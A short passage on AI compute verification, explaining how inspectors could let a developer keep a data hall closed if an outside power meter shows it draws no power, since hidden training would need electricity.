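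Inspectors could agree to stay out of a locked data hall if the developer switched it off and a power meter outside the door read zero. An honest developer with a serious secret might accept going without the hall for a few weeks, but the arrangement would be no use to a developer that wanted the hall for hidden training, because training needs power.
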